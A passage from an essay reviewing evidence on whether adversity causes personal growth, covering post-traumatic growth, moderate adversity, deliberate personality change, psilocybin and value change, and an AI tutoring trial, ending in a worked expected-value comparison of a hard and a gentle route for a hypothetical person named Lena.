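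Only three studies in the meta-analysis covered personal strengths, and none covered appreciation of life or changed priorities. Survivors often describe the latter two, which are perhaps the kinds of growth closest to a change in values. The search ended in December 2014, so the meta-analysis leaves out later studies.

Positive events, such as marriage or a new job, were followed by growth too. Mangelsdorf and colleagues did not find generally greater growth after negative events. Mastery grew more after positive events. For relationships, the studies with earlier measurements showed no clear difference, but some of the other evidence showed more growth after negative events, and the researchers suggest that suffering may matter more for relationships. Only a quarter of the effect sizes came from positive events, and no study had tracked spirituality after a positive event.

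Positive events can also be difficult. The researchers counted childbirth as positive, and studies of new parents' marriages accounted for many of the early declines in relationships after positive events. So growth after positive events suggests that people can grow without a disaster, though they may still need a challenge.

The control groups raise a more serious problem. Only about a fifth of the studies had a control group, and only seven matched its members to the people who had been through the event. Where a comparison was possible, people who had been through a negative event changed on average by 0.03 standard deviations less than the controls, and people who had been through a positive event changed by 0.08 less. Of 30 statistical tests, 23 found no clear difference. In the longer studies of self-esteem after negative events, the controls tended to do better.

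Mangelsdorf and colleagues point out that the controls may have had important events of their own, which would hide some of the effect. That is possible, but the rising curves still aren't evidence that the events caused the growth. The evidence for growth after positive events has the same weakness, so the meta-analysis can't show that positive events produce as much growth as suffering. Still, the longitudinal evidence gives little reason to think suffering has a special power to improve people.

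Two studies of maltreated children are possible exceptions, because the children's social behaviour improved more than that of other children. The improvement could have been recovery, though, since researchers first measured these children after the maltreatment. A later study that Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe is more encouraging for Lena. High school students who went on an exchange programme gained more self-esteem than classmates who stayed at home. Living abroad is demanding, but exchange students choose it and most of them aren't in danger. The students weren't randomly assigned to go, so they may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

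In *What makes a thriver?*, Mangelsdorf and Eid had earlier asked 342 Americans and 341 Indians how much they had grown after their best and worst experiences. The two ratings correlated at 0.63 in one country and 0.67 in the other, so people who reported more growth from their worst experience tended to report more from their best one too. Those who often felt positive emotions reported more growth of both kinds, but this explains only part of the link, because the correlations are still about 0.48 and 0.54 after controlling for positive emotions.

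In one of the two samples, the severity of a person's worst event had a correlation of 0.07 with the growth she reported after it. If suffering caused the growth, we might expect worse events to lead to more of it. But participants reported their perceived growth only once, and a habit of seeing one's life as a story of progress could produce the same pattern.

### Whether some adversity is better than none

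People who have never faced a setback may cope badly with their first. Seery, Holman and Silver tested this idea in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010) by repeatedly surveying a national sample of 2,398 Americans over several years. Participants reported how often they had experienced each of 37 negative events, such as a parent's death or a serious illness. Those with some past adversity had less distress and higher life satisfaction than those with a lot or none, and recent misfortunes affected them least.

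The proposed explanation is that stress toughens people if it is limited and they have time to recover. Seery and colleagues compare this to exercise, since muscles weaken without use but too much training injures them. Some of the research they cite suggests that the benefit might come from experience of being in control rather than from pain. Infant monkeys that could control their own supply of food and water later showed less fear and explored more than monkeys that couldn't, and they apparently gained this experience without any hardship.

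Later evidence for the finding is mixed. The 2024 paper *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* describes later research as largely supportive. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* reports a laboratory follow-up in which people with moderate past adversity rated the pain of a cold-water test as milder and had a weaker threat response during a stressful intelligence test. But *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* found no benefit from moderate adversity, and notes that earlier work on chronic stress had also found none. The research on chronic stress matters for Lena because months of exhausting work are closer to chronic stress than to a single shock.

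*The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* (Hirch, 2026) also failed to find the pattern, in 5,064 older adults in England. Each additional type of adverse event was associated with 30% higher odds of depressive symptoms and with lower life satisfaction and quality of life. Tests for a curve found none. But the study covered only 22 types of event and counted each type once, and Seery and colleagues had warned that a short list could hide the difference between no adversity and a little. It also measured well-being only once, about half of the original sample was missing from the analysis, and depressed people may have remembered more misfortunes.

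Even if the original result is right, it gives the assistant little guidance. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* puts Seery's moderate range at one to nine events. Most adults are probably already within that range, and Lena may be too. People who report none of the 37 events may also be unusual in other ways, such as having fewer people close enough to lose. All these studies measured well-being or reactions to stress, and a person could become tougher without changing what she cares about.

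### Changing on purpose

People may be able to grow by deciding to change, without going through a crisis. Blackie and Hudson (2022) studied both trauma and the desire to change in *Trauma exposure and short-term volitional personality trait change*. They recruited 146 people in the UK who had been through a traumatic event in the past month, and 146 people of the same age and gender who had not been through one in the past year. Over 16 weeks, participants completed up to eight personality questionnaires and said how much they wanted to change.

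The researchers found no sign of growth from trauma. Agreeableness, which includes kindness and trust, rose slightly in the control group but not in the trauma group, and the other traits showed no clear difference. In the trauma group, people who did not want to become more agreeable became less agreeable, and those who saw the trauma as central to their lives became less conscientious. Support from others was associated with improvement only in the control group.

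The study began after the trauma, so it can't show how the trauma had already changed people, and 16 weeks may be too short. Changes in agreeableness varied much more in the trauma group, so some people may have grown kinder and others harder even though the average stayed flat. The trauma group wanted to change no more than the controls did. On average, participants wanted more of all five traits, so people evidently don't need trauma to want to improve.

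Blackie and Hudson also describe an analysis of 12 studies in which people who set a goal of changing a trait tended to change in that direction. Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a more active approach in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*. About 1,500 adults chose a trait to change and used a smartphone coaching app for three months. These participants reported changing about half a standard deviation more in the direction they wanted than people on a waiting list. Friends and relatives also noticed a change in people who wanted to increase a trait, but not in those who wanted to decrease one. The changes were still there three months later.

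Therapy can change traits too. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks, with the largest gains in emotional stability. But many participants had sought treatment because they were anxious or depressed, so some of the change was probably recovery.

The app is the best evidence that someone can choose a modest change and get it without first suffering. But it measured traits, and people used it to change in ways they already wanted. Lena doesn't yet want what she would come to value through the posting, so an app that helps her become more organised is a poor test of whether she could come to care about relief work without adversity.

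Trials of psychedelic drugs come closer to measuring values. Griffiths and colleagues (2018) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to 75 healthy volunteers who were also starting a programme of meditation and other spiritual practices. Six months later, those who had received high doses reported more gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to others and meaning in life than those who had received a very low dose. People who knew them also noticed positive changes. But the volunteers were already interested in spiritual practice, and a high dose is hard to mistake for a very low one, so their expectations may have contributed to the results.

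These sessions can be distressing. Carbonaro and colleagues (2016) surveyed nearly 2,000 people about their worst experience with psilocybin mushrooms, usually outside any trial. Of these, 39% ranked it among the five most challenging experiences of their lives, and 84% said they had benefited from it. The 84% were again judging their own growth. A powerful drug session may also be transformative in Paul's sense, so an assistant that recommended one instead of the posting would face the original problem again.

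Few studies in this area have measured values directly. In one, Oishi and colleagues (2017) found that a major earthquake was associated with a move towards occupations that help others. In another, which involved no adversity, the psychologist Milton Rokeach had students in the 1960s rank their values. He then showed them that many students ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than other people's. The exercise took less than an hour, but more than a year later, the students who did it still ranked equality higher than a control group did.

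This suggests that a short, nearly painless experience can have a lasting effect on someone's values. But moving equality up a list is a much smaller change than coming to love relief work. The students also hadn't asked anyone to change their values, which shows why a painless route may need as much scrutiny as a painful one. If Lena's assistant found an equally efficient exercise for relief work, she ought to know its purpose before she started.

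### Taking the difficulty out of learning

An assistant that looks for gentler routes could also remove too much difficulty. The clearest evidence comes from schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without help from GPT-4. One group had an ordinary chat assistant that would give them answers, and another had a tutor designed to give hints instead.

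During practice, students with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than students with no AI, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. The researchers then took the AI away and gave everyone an exam. Students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same. So the hints avoided the harm, but the large gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

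The trial measured the students' skill, not whether they came to care more or less about mathematics or became better people. It still illustrates a difference between difficulty and harm, since students who worked through the problems needed the effort but didn't need to be miserable. If something similar is true of patience or courage, an assistant looking for an easier route for Lena should try to remove the danger and exhaustion but keep the hard conversations and the practice.

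### Comparing a hard route with a gentle one

Suppose Lena wants to grow in some particular way and has two routes. A hardship has a 30% chance of producing growth worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of lasting harm worth −12. A gentler route has only a 10% chance of the same growth but carries no risk of harm. The expected values are

$$\text{hardship} = 0.30(10) - 0.20(12) = 0.6,$$

$$\text{gentler route} = 0.10(10) = 1.0.$$

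The gentler route comes out ahead, although it is only a third as likely to work as the hardship. An assistant that considered only growth would choose the hardship. All the numbers are invented, and fairly small changes would reverse the result. The table shows how much each number would have to change to reverse it if the others stayed the same.

| Number | In the example | Hardship does better if it is |
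|---|---|---|
| Value of the growth | 10 | above 12 |
| Chance of growth through hardship | 30% | above 34% |
| Chance of lasting harm | 20% | below about 17% |
| Size of the harm | 12 | below 10 |
| Chance of growth by the gentler route | 10% | below 6% |

The evidence doesn't supply any of these five numbers. Most studies report how much a group changed on average, which doesn't show how many people grew. The American military study found a group of soldiers who declined and none who grew. Deployment may not have caused all of the decline, but the result should still make an assistant doubt the 30% and worry that 20% is too low for the harm. The trial of the app showed that people can change traits they want to change by the gentler route, but not how likely they are to change as deeply as people hope to through hardship.

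The chances in the example also have to be chances that each route causes growth. If they are only the shares of people who grow, and 10% of people would have grown anyway, the gentler route adds nothing to Lena's chance of growth. The hardship raises that chance by 20 percentage points, which adds 2, but its risk of harm still subtracts 2.4. Lena would do best to carry on as she was. The control groups in the meta-analysis suggest that this is a real possibility.

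The two routes may also have different results. If the gentler route produced shallower growth, worth less than 6, the hardship would do better. And if Lena wanted to have endured something, the gentler route could not provide that.

She may be able to try both routes. If she tries the gentler one first and takes on the hardship only if that fails, the expected value is $1.0 + 0.9(0.6) = 1.54$, more than for either route alone. This assumes that her chance of growing through hardship is the same after the gentler route fails. If the failure shows that she is hard to change, and that chance is really below 24%, she should stop there, because the risk of harm would outweigh the expected growth.

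The calculation leaves out Lena's misery during the hardship, which counts against it, and any good she does for other people, which might count heavily in its favour. It also values the growth at 10 without specifying whether Lena is judging before or after the posting. If she now sees no value in becoming the person the posting would make her, the growth is worth 0 and the hardship comes to −2.4. After she returns, she might value the same growth at 20, which would bring the hardship to 3.6 and the gentler route to 2.
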